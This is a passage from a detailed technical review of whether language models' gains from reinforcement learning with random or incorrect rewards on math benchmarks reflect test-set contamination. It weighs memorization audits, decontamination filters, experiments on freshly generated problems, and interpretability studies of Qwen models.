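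The answers differ even more clearly. On AIME 2024, the model answered four problems correctly when given the full text, and also four when given 80%, 60% or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly with the full text, one with 80% and none with less. Averaged over sixteen sampled answers, cutting the text to 60% lowered accuracy from 18.3% to 14.6% on AIME 2024 and from 6.9% to 0.8% on AIME 2025. On AMC, hiding the last 60% of every problem reduced the number of correct answers only from 44 to 36.

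MinervaMath dates from 2022, yet the model reproduced only one of its 272 problems, so the benchmarks don't divide simply into old and new. Evidently a benchmark can be public for years without the model learning its text. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) nonetheless treat MinervaMath as contaminated in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, partly because spurious rewards changed the model's score on it so much. That argument is circular if the aim is to find out whether contamination caused the gains.

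Llama3.1-8B, a base model, is a weak comparison for the answer rates. It answered only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems correctly in this setup, so little can be inferred from its 2.4% on the truncated ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better control because it solved 43.6% of the complete problems. It also solved 15.0% of the truncated ones, so a model can get a fair number of answers right with two fifths of the text missing. But it kept only about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

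A comparison within the Qwen family also suggests that the test does not measure mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves more of the complete problems than the base model does, at 83.6%, but it answered only 31.8% of the truncated ones, compared with 53.6% for the base model. Instruction tuning may have made it less likely to continue a question before answering it, which would hide whatever it had memorized.

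### How often the test gives a false alarm

The contrast with new problems is convincing only if the test rarely flags problems that a model cannot have seen. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured this on seven models, using the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. Three of the models could have seen the 2025 problems, but none could have seen the 2026 problems. Given 40% or 60% of a problem's text, no model reproduced the rest exactly. Given 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases, because AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete.

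Wu and colleagues' own results show the same weakness. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of five problems and Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest of three. The figures at 40% and 60% are therefore much better evidence of contamination than those at 80%.

MATH-500 problems are also short. When they are cut at 60% of their length, 36% have eight words or fewer left, and such short endings are easier to predict. Anand tested the effect of this with a looser measure, which flags a completion when its word overlap with the true ending reaches 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completions on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" accounted for about a fifth of all flags. Most of the other flags on short endings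 seem to come from problems whose opening largely determines the ending.

To remove this effect, Anand counted only the problems that a model completed well and that models from other families mostly did not. At the 60% threshold, this test still flagged 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with between 0.6% and 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5 instruct line.

Anand did not test Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the audit gives a rough idea of how much of that model's 54.6% reproduction rate could come from guessing. The same five models reproduced between 1.2% and 3.0% of the MATH-500 endings exactly, and Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% in the original study. Predictable endings may therefore account for a few percentage points, but far less than 54.6.

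### What Alibaba removed from its training data

Alibaba's developers say they filtered test problems out of their data. For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues looked for training texts that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a test problem. They discarded a match if the ratio for the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words found in the same order in both texts, was also above 0.6. This removed near copies as well. For example, they discarded a MATH training problem that asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, because a test problem asks the same about division by 9.

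Yang and colleagues say they checked the pretraining data against "datasets such as" MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They name AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 only for the later training stages, which the base model never went through. The pretraining filter may not have covered those two contests, which would fit the high reproduction rates on both.

The result on MATH-500 is harder to explain, because the developers did filter their training data for matches with the dataset its problems come from. A search for shared runs of words could miss a translated or reworded copy, but a model could hardly learn the exact English wording from such a copy. The perfect-powers question is about 17 words long, which is long enough for the filter to catch a verbatim copy.

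Qwen2.5-Math-7B was probably exposed to some of the problems before its mathematical training. It started from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, which reproduced the endings of 21.2% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text. The rate rose to 54.6% after training on the mathematical corpus, either because more copies got through the filter or because further mathematical training strengthened the model's memorization of text it had already seen.

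The Qwen developers describe similar precautions in other reports. According to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), they removed any training data for their coding models that shared a run of ten words with MATH or GSM8K. For the previous generation, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) also compares scores on full test sets with scores on the problems that had no 13-word overlap with the training data. The scores were consistent, and the developers concluded that contamination did not significantly affect performance. They did not make that comparison for Qwen2.5-Math, and all three reports came out before Wu and colleagues published their test, so none of them responds to it. Two of the researchers behind *Spurious Rewards Paradox* work at Alibaba, and their paper accepts that Qwen2.5 is contaminated, but it is a research paper, not a statement from the Qwen developers.

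### Qwen3 and other audits

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3, the next generation of Alibaba's models. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the problem's text. The second column is for versions trained further after pretraining, and Anand measured the Qwen2.5-7B figure in that column.

| Model | Base version | Version with further training |
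|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Larger base models reproduce more of the benchmark, and the 14-billion-parameter one comes fairly close to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. None of the Qwen3 models reproduced any AIME 2025 problem at this length. Yan and colleagues also found the pattern in Qwen3-8B, though more weakly than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and did not find it in Llama or OLMo 2.

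Anand, by contrast, found almost no sign of recall specific to Qwen3. The two audits are compatible, because both Qwen3 models in Anand's study had been through further training, which seems to suppress this kind of completion. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model had not seen the problems. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 endings, but only 2.6% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on output from its R1 system.

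Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also use partial prompts to audit benchmarks. They recommend treating contaminated sets as tests of memory, not evidence of reasoning. *DCR* (2025) uses a different method and finds signs of contamination outside mathematics, with a score of 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, a 2013 benchmark for judging the sentiment of sentences.

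*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports results that fit the contamination explanation less well. Its audit checks whether a model finds a problem's text less likely when other problems from the same benchmark come before it, and takes this as a sign of memorization. By this measure, Qwen3-4B had memorized 45.9% of MATH. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark, scored 14.9%, which gives some idea of the false-positive rate. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored higher than Qwen, at 51.2% and 70.8%. If the method is reliable, contamination with MATH is common, and Qwen differs from Llama mainly in how readily its base models reproduce the benchmark's text.

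### From remembered questions to correct answers

Reproducing a question doesn't prove that a model has memorized its solution. Once Qwen2.5-7B has written out the rest of the perfect-powers question, it has the complete problem and could find the seven values of n by ordinary reasoning.

The MATH-500 totals are consistent with that possibility. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the 273 problems it reproduced at its usual rate of 72.2%, those problems would account for about 197 of its 268 correct answers on truncated problems. The other 71 would come from the remaining 227 problems, a rate of 31%, which is about the same as the instruct version's overall rate on truncated problems.

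On AMC, the same calculation works less well. The model reproduced 35 problems and got 36 answers right. At its usual rate of 53.0%, it would have solved about 19 of the 35, so it would have had to solve about 17 of the other 48, a rate of 36%. That seems unlikely, because the instruct version scored only 7.2% on truncated AMC problems. The base model probably did much better than usual on the problems it could reproduce, either because it had memorised their solutions or because training on them had made it better at solving them. It may also have memorised some of the other 48 with slightly different wording.

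Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's responses to truncated problems contain coherent reasoning and even valid Python, and infer that it may have seen the problems with detailed solutions. But the model also solved Shao and colleagues' three versions of the base-six problem with changed numbers. Memorizing the original answer cannot explain this, although memorizing a method could. A model might learn a method from many versions of one problem, such as the near copies Alibaba found in its data. Three variants of one easy problem are a small sample, and researchers have built a larger set of modified MATH problems, MATH-Perturb, for such checks.

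Contamination alone also doesn't explain the gains from reinforcement learning. The untrained model already had these memories when it scored 49.4%, so the explanation must include why it used them so little. The chat template may be one reason. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated problems inside it, the share of correct answers at the 60% cut fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The template also lowers accuracy on complete problems, so training that overcomes its effect could restore recall, reasoning or both.

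Exposure to the benchmark is not enough to produce a gain. Anand searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for passages of 25 consecutive words from the middle of MATH-500 problems and found them for 77 of the 219 problems that were long enough. Yet OLMo 2 showed no recall in Yan and colleagues' test, and Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards had almost no effect on its base model or made it worse. The contamination explanation can therefore apply only to models that have seen the problems and can recall them. Even among those models, the gains don't closely follow the amount of recall. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced less than half as much of MATH-500 as the math model did, but its largest gain was bigger. Training on problems that the model cannot have seen would test more directly whether recall causes the gains.

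## Training with spurious rewards on problems the model cannot have seen

Wu and colleagues used newly generated problems to choose between two explanations for the gains on MATH-500. One is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so good at mathematics that even a noisy reward helps it. The other is contamination, meaning that the gains come from retrieving memorized answers. The model cannot have memorized answers to new problems, so spurious rewards should improve its results on them if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

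### Generating new problems

The researchers wrote a program to generate a dataset of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. Its building blocks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make a longer expression, the program joins two shorter ones with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, chosen at random. Each join counts as one step, so a five-step expression can combine a four-step expression with a single block, or a three-step expression with a one-step expression. The dataset has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. Every problem begins with the same instruction to evaluate the expression step by step and box the final value.

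The published five-step example is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The fractions, squares and cubes are building blocks, which leaves five operations:

1. 76/4 divided by 19/5 is 19/3.8 = 5.
2. 5 − 42,875 = −42,870.
3. 94/6 divided by −42,870 is about −0.000365.
4. 2,025 − (−0.000365) = 2,025.000365.
5. 2,025.000365 + 6,561 = 8,586.000365.

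The reference answer has eleven decimal places. A model may have trained on a lot of similar arithmetic, but it is very unlikely to have memorized this expression.

Wu and colleagues first tested the untrained Qwen2.5 models. With the chat template, accuracy fell gradually as the expressions got longer, as expected if a model is calculating and sometimes makes mistakes. Without it, accuracy was highest at three steps and then declined.

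### Partial credit for close answers

If the reward required an exact match, the model would almost never earn it on answers with this many decimals. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 with a graded one:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the reference answer, and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the clipping limit. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and reaches its maximum when the answer is off by 1. The second depends on the error relative to the size of the correct answer. For the example above, the formula gives these rewards:

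| Model's answer | Absolute penalty | Relative penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8586 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.9998 |
| 8585.9 | 0.0502 | 0.0000 | 0.9498 |
| 8585 | 0.5000 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 8000 | 0.5000 | 0.0341 | 0.4659 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 |

A model that added the two squares and ignored the rest of the expression would get 8586 and still earn almost the full reward. An answer of 8000 is off by 586 but earns about 0.47, nearly as much as an answer that is off by 1. An average reward of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the answers are exact and the other half earn nothing, or that nearly all of them are slightly wrong.

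The grading gives GRPO a training signal even when no rollout is right. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts answer 8000 and one answers 8500, which earns 0.495, only 0.03 more than the others. After normalization, the better answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct answer among 16 would get under the usual reward.

### Results with five and ten steps

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for validation. They used correct, random and incorrect-label rewards, and added an inverted reward that favours wrong answers. They plot average reward over 300 training steps but don't give final scores in the text.

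Exact answers are too rare here for pass@16 to serve as a ceiling, so the researchers used Max@16, the highest reward among 16 answers from the untrained model. With correct rewards, the trained model's average reward rose steadily and passed Max@16 at both lengths. The researchers conclude that the model learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Sixteen samples don't cover everything a model can produce, but passing Max@16 is better evidence of learning than a rise that stops at the untrained model's ceiling.

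With random or incorrect-label rewards, performance either stayed near its starting level or improved slightly and unsteadily. These gains faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed quickly. All the competing explanations would predict this, because an inverted reward consistently pushes the model toward bad answers.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the ten-step problems. Even with correct rewards, it did not exceed its own Max@16, and with spurious rewards it fell below its starting score under greedy decoding. They accept that Qwen is better at mathematics than Llama, but argue that this strength can't have caused the MATH-500 gains, because it did not lead to reliable gains from spurious rewards on clean problems. They write that the results "rule out" the strength hypothesis and "directly imply" contamination.

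### What else changed in the clean experiment

That conclusion does not follow, because strength and contamination are not the only possible explanations, and contamination was not the only difference between the two experiments. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The move from MATH-500 to RandomCalculation also changed the task, the scoring and the training questions.

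If random rewards help mainly by moving the model away from bad ways of answering, the change of task matters because the gain depends on how often the model is right once it answers properly. Suppose training repairs a fifth of the responses. The model's score rises by 14 points if it solves 70% of the problems when it answers properly, but by only two points if it solves 10%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about 70% of MATH-500 when it gets the bare question, but a much smaller share of the long arithmetic problems. If the gains come from repair, they should be large on MATH-500, small on five-step problems and almost zero on ten-step problems, even without any memorized answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the small five-step gains to the model learning the answer format, which is a form of repair. The same process could produce much larger gains on a benchmark where the model is usually right.

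Plain arithmetic also offers fewer alternative methods. Competition problems can often be solved in several ways, and a model may seldom use a good method it has already learned. A ten-step calculation mostly requires getting ten operations right in a row. Random changes to the model might lead it to use a better method on competition problems, but they are unlikely to make its multiplication more accurate.

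The graded score could also make an improvement in accuracy look smaller on the plots. If 20% of the answers went from slightly wrong to exact, accuracy would rise by 20 points, but the average reward would rise by only about 0.10, because the slightly wrong answers were already earning nearly 0.5. This can't explain why correct rewards produced a clear rise on the same scale and random rewards did not.

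The training questions differed too. Wu and colleagues used 700 arithmetic problems of a single length, whereas Shao and colleagues used far more questions, from DeepScaleR. A 2026 study by Clay and colleagues, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, suggests that such differences matter. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the study found that Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on math questions, but when the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. The benchmarks were equally contaminated in both cases, so contamination can't explain the difference.

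A closer test would keep the DeepScaleR training and change only the benchmark, using new competition problems about as hard as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench are both new but much harder. Most of the spurious-reward gains disappeared on AIME 2025. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that Yan and colleagues found gains from spurious rewards on LiveMathBench, though smaller than on the contaminated benchmarks. They tentatively attribute these gains to format or to abilities the model had not been using.

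### Logic problems newer than the models

In *Mirage or Method?*, a different group looked for gains outside mathematics. They trained the general model Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They tested both on KOR-Bench, whose reasoning problems are designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. In Operation, one of its five categories, each problem defines a new mathematical operation that the model must apply.

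KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after both Qwen2.5-7B and the base version of Llama3.1-8B. The researchers also ran the partial-prompt test on it, and neither model reproduced the ending of a single problem, whether given 40%, 60% or 80% of the text.

Spurious rewards still raised both models' scores on Operation. The table compares these results with those on MATH-500, for which the group trained the models on DeepScaleR instead. The third column shows how often the most common of 16 answers was right before training.

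| Model and test | One answer, untrained | Most common of 16, untrained | Random rewards | Incorrect labels | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 46.0% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 73.6% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 54.2% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 46.3% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 38.6% |

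Random rewards added 26.4 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on Operation, more than the 16.7 points they added on MATH-500. Memorized benchmark answers can't explain the gain on Operation, so contamination is not necessary for random rewards to help. Contamination could still contribute to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500, which this experiment did not test.

Much of Qwen's improvement may have come from giving its most common answer more reliably, which alone would have added 18.8 points on Operation and 13.4 on MATH-500. But having a better common answer is evidently not enough to ensure improvement, because Llama could have gained 13.8 points this way on MATH-500 and instead lost 5.7.

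Answer format probably contributes too. A format reward raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.8 from random rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the format reward added 10.0 points, so format accounts for a smaller share of its 26.4-point gain.

The gains did not extend to most of the other logic tests. In the Counterfactual category, where problems start from fictional premises, random rewards added 13.6 points for Qwen but 0.8 for Llama. In the remaining three categories, they changed Qwen's scores by −1.2 to +0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.2 to 5.2. On BBH, an older collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen lost 12.5 points. Correct rewards improved both models on all of these tests. The paper attributes the difference to how capable each model already was at each task.

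The paper's table gives one score for each reward, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between runs. This matters most for the smaller changes under random rewards.

### Random rewards at different stages of OLMo 2

*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports repeated runs on saved copies of OLMo 2 from two stages of its original training. The first stage, P1, used mostly web text, and the second, P2, used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused material. The researchers trained each copy for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, using four seeds for correct rewards and eight for coin-flip rewards.

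Early in P1, after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added only 0.4 points on average and random rewards added 0.5. By the end of P1, after nearly 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards now added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3.

The model scored 13.5% five billion tokens into P2, and training it from there with random rewards added an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs improved greatly, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, so they improved little, if at all, as a group.

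The effect also appeared and disappeared as the original training continued. Across twelve copies from P2, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points for only three. Shao and colleagues tested random rewards on only one version of the OLMo 2 base model, so their failure to improve it on MATH-500 is weak evidence that OLMo 2 cannot benefit from such rewards.

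These results also limit what one can infer from RandomCalculation. Wu and colleagues plotted two random-reward runs for each length. If half of all runs succeeded, as with this copy of OLMo 2, both runs at a given length would fail a quarter of the time, and all four runs across the two lengths would fail about 6% of the time. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence that random rewards don't often produce large gains on such arithmetic, but it can't rule out occasional ones.

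Because the word problems were generated, the model is unlikely to have memorized their answers, though the researchers acknowledge that copies could still exist in so large a body of training data. OLMo 2 may also have been trained on many similar problems during P2. The researchers don't consider this contamination because, they argue, a model that applies a familiar procedure to new numbers is generalizing.

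In another experiment, the researchers replaced the text of every training question with random tokens but kept the surrounding instruction, which told the model to solve the math problem, show its reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. They started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into P2, which solved 20.5% of the test problems. The best of 32 random-reward runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, every measurement across 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The researchers report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

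The 68.5% is the best run's score rather than a typical one, and picking that run requires knowing the correct answers. But no run without the instruction came close to it. During training, the model had no real problem to solve and no solution to rehearse, so the instruction must have mattered. It may have led the model to practise reasoning toward a number and presenting it in the required form. The paper acknowledges that random rewards may simply have taught the model a more reliable way of producing answers.

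## Whether training makes the model retrieve memorized answers

In the tests by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 49.4% on MATH-500 before it was trained with rewards. If it had already memorized the answers to many of the problems, something must have kept it from giving them. Anyone who explains the gains by contamination has to identify that obstacle and show how a reward assigned by coin flip could remove it.

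The training questions make the retrieval explanation harder to support. Chen and colleagues believe the model had not seen the DeepScaleR questions, because those questions come from AMC, AIME and two other collections, none of which Alibaba lists among its sources for Qwen2.5-Math. They may be wrong, since the base model can reproduce much of the AMC test set. Even if it had seen some of the questions, training on one set would still have to make the model retrieve memorized answers to another.

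### How training can bring out stored answers

Training can make a model retrieve memorized answers when the reward is accurate. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on factual questions. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training. On one question set, Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen, from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama and from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo.

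The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions that a model first got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those where at least 65 of the 128 samples were right, and about 52% of those where nine to 16 were right. Where none were right, it fixed only 6% to 13%. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually answer the questions that training fixed. So a model can store an answer that it rarely gives first, and training on other questions can make that answer the usual one.

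However, much of this gain depended on rewarding correct answers. Training only on questions whose correct answer never appeared in the 128 samples produced about 83% of the full gain, because the model occasionally gave a correct answer during training and the reward reinforced it. A random reward would be just as likely to reinforce a wrong answer. The study therefore makes it plausible that the model has memorized answers it rarely produces, but doesn't explain how random rewards could make it produce them more often.

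### Comparing responses before and after training

Wu and colleagues looked for signs of retrieval by comparing the model's responses before and after training. One of their measures is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and their longest shared sequence has $\ell$ words, the usual score is $2\ell/(m+n)$. For example, "add 1 to both sides" and "add 1 to all parts" each have five words and share three in order, so they score 0.6.

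| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's responses changed much less on MATH-500 than on the newly generated arithmetic. Wu and colleagues take this as a further sign of contamination. Because overlap on MATH-500 was higher with spurious rewards than with correct ones, they infer that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers, while correct rewards also help it find new ways of reasoning.

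The arithmetic results undermine the second inference. Overlap was also higher with spurious rewards on arithmetic, by a wider margin at ten steps, even though the model had no memorized answers to retrieve. A simpler explanation is that random rewards change the model less because the updates they produce largely cancel out.

The difference between the benchmarks could also have other causes. Solutions to school competition problems follow fixed patterns, so two independent solutions to the same problem will share many phrases. In long decimal calculations, rounding differently in one line can change most of the numbers that follow. An average over all the problems also reveals little about those the model got wrong before training and right afterward, which matter most here.

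The researchers' second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01. If the second model gives both 0.5, it is about 0.37.

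Wu and colleagues found a lower divergence on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, and again took this as a sign of memorization. But the divergence also depends on how certain the model already was. For a choice between two options, a small push $\delta$ to the log-odds produces a divergence of about $p(1-p)\delta^2/2$, where $p$ is the probability of one option. The same push has about five times as much effect at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.95$. The divergence will therefore be lower on any text the model already predicts with confidence, whether it has memorized that text or only learned how such solutions are usually written.

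They also propose that the memorized answers already had high probabilities before training, and only the answer format was improbable. Once the model learns the format, they argue, clipping's supposed preference for likely tokens leads it to produce those answers. As evidence, they had the model trained with random rewards answer 100 problems from each benchmark, then measured the probabilities that this model and the untrained one gave to the numbers in those answers. On MATH-500 the probabilities were high both before and after training, while on ten-step arithmetic they varied widely.

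However, a number near the end of a solution often follows from the lines above it. A model that has just written 2 · 2 · 2 will give 8 a high probability even if it has not memorized the problem. The account also doesn't explain the first step, because a random reward does not favor the answer format, and a bias toward likely tokens would not help the model learn a format that starts out improbable.

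### Perplexity on questions and answers

Yan and colleagues ask why a model would produce memorized answers only after training with wrong rewards. They propose that this training makes the model recall answers instead of reasoning, and they look for evidence of that change inside the model. They use Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B for comparison.

They begin with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. For an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, to a question $X$, it is

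$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives every token a probability of 0.9.

The researchers measured perplexity before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps with the incorrect-label reward. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. They call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a sign that the model learns a shortcut from the question to a stored answer and loses some of its general grasp of language. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which they use as an uncontaminated benchmark, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

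The rise on the full text isn't specific to models that showed recall, since it also happened in the two that showed none. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses and does nothing to preserve its ability to predict the wording of questions. The fall on the answers is more suggestive of recall, because the model predicts each answer straight from the question, without written reasoning. But the incorrect-label reward also trains the model to finish with a short answer, and MATH-500 answers are often small whole numbers, so this training could also contribute to the fall. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems would help separate recall from this effect, but the paper's discussion groups the two years together.

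Yan and colleagues also repeated the partial-prompt test after training. On MATH-500 questions that the model had started getting right, it reproduced the missing text more closely and completed it correctly more often. This is more direct evidence of stronger recall, because improvement at mathematics alone should not make a model reproduce a question's wording more accurately. However, a model could recall a question without recalling its answer.

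### Copying and resetting layers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Many researchers think models store factual knowledge mainly in their MLPs.

Yan and colleagues used activation patching to find which layers account for the effect of training. They ran the same question through the trained and untrained models, copied one layer's output from the trained model into the untrained one, and checked whether the untrained model got the answer right. Copying from MLPs restored more correct answers than copying from attention. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21.

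From this and other measurements, they infer a two-part circuit. Layers 18 to 20 are the "Functional Anchor", which triggers retrieval of the memorized answer. Layers 21 onward are "Structural Adapters", which adjust the model's internal representation to carry that signal to the output. The patching results alone don't single out layers 18 to 20, because recovery was also high in earlier layers.

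Qwen3-8B is a difficult case for this explanation. It reproduces benchmark text and improved greatly when trained with incorrect rewards, yet its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute the patching results to weaker leakage, and they found signs of the circuit in Qwen3-8B using other methods.

Next they tested the circuit by replacing the MLP weights in selected layers. They used "leakage" questions, which the model had answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward.

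| Version of the model | MATH-500 leakage questions | MinervaMath leakage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained, with trained layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, and resetting layers 21 and 22 removed six. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests samples of 50 questions, so the two resets would differ by only three questions on MATH-500. The first reset also changed one more layer than the second. Resetting three layers elsewhere in the model would have shown whether layers 18 to 20 are special.

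Replacing layers 18 to 22 of the untrained model with their trained versions lowered its MinervaMath score from 50% to 46%. The proposed circuit may be necessary for some of the gain, but it did not produce any gain by itself. Resetting the anchor layers had a larger effect on a smaller version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reducing its accuracy on 38 leakage questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 correct answers to one.

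### Scaling neurons up and down

The researchers also picked ten neurons in each layer they tested and multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the trained model was answering. Layer 18 was the most sensitive. Accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks fell by 3.8 points when they suppressed the chosen neurons there and rose by 4.4 points when they amplified them. They found no systematic pattern on the clean benchmark.

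These effects are small compared with a 20-point gain from training. An appendix chart covering all 28 layers also shows large swings in accuracy far from the proposed circuit. At layer 12, for example, accuracy ranged from 40.0% to 57.5%. Every value is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with a sample of 40 questions. The standard error for a sample of that size is about eight points.

Another problem is that the team preferred neurons that were very active and whose output pointed toward tokens in the correct answer. Amplifying such neurons could help the model give the right answer even if the model had not memorized it. The lack of a pattern on the clean benchmark partly weakens this objection, but the model solves few of those problems anyway.

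Two of the published responses show how hard it is to identify retrieval. In the first example, the model has to solve −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and find a + b. The solution is −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4. One response reaches this by algebra and confirms it with a short program. The other uses a program that adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, and gives 3.

Yan and colleagues describe the second response as a failed retrieval, partly because some later layers still pushed toward 4. But the response contains a programming mistake that fully explains why it produced 3, and 4 appears earlier in the response as the uncorrected upper bound.

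The other example looks much more like memory. The question asks for the sum of an infinite series of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the chosen neurons amplified, the model predicted that its program would print partial sums that passed 2 at the sixth term and reached 2.519 by the twentieth. It then concluded that the sums approach 2. This answer contradicts the model's own calculation, so it probably came from somewhere else, perhaps from memory or from amplifying neurons that favored the token "2".

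In a final test, the researchers used a classifier to flag questions likely to trigger recall, based on activity in layer 19. For each flagged question, they halved the activity of 50 selected neurons. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 leakage questions from MATH-500, and the intervention turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones, reducing accuracy from 100% to 85.16%. The classifier flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

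Yan and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000004 for the drop in accuracy, but they had chosen questions that the trained model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The unchanged scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench add no evidence, since the intervention never took place there. Even taken at face value, the test shows that only 19 of the 128 new successes depended on the selected neurons.

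### Which questions count as leaked

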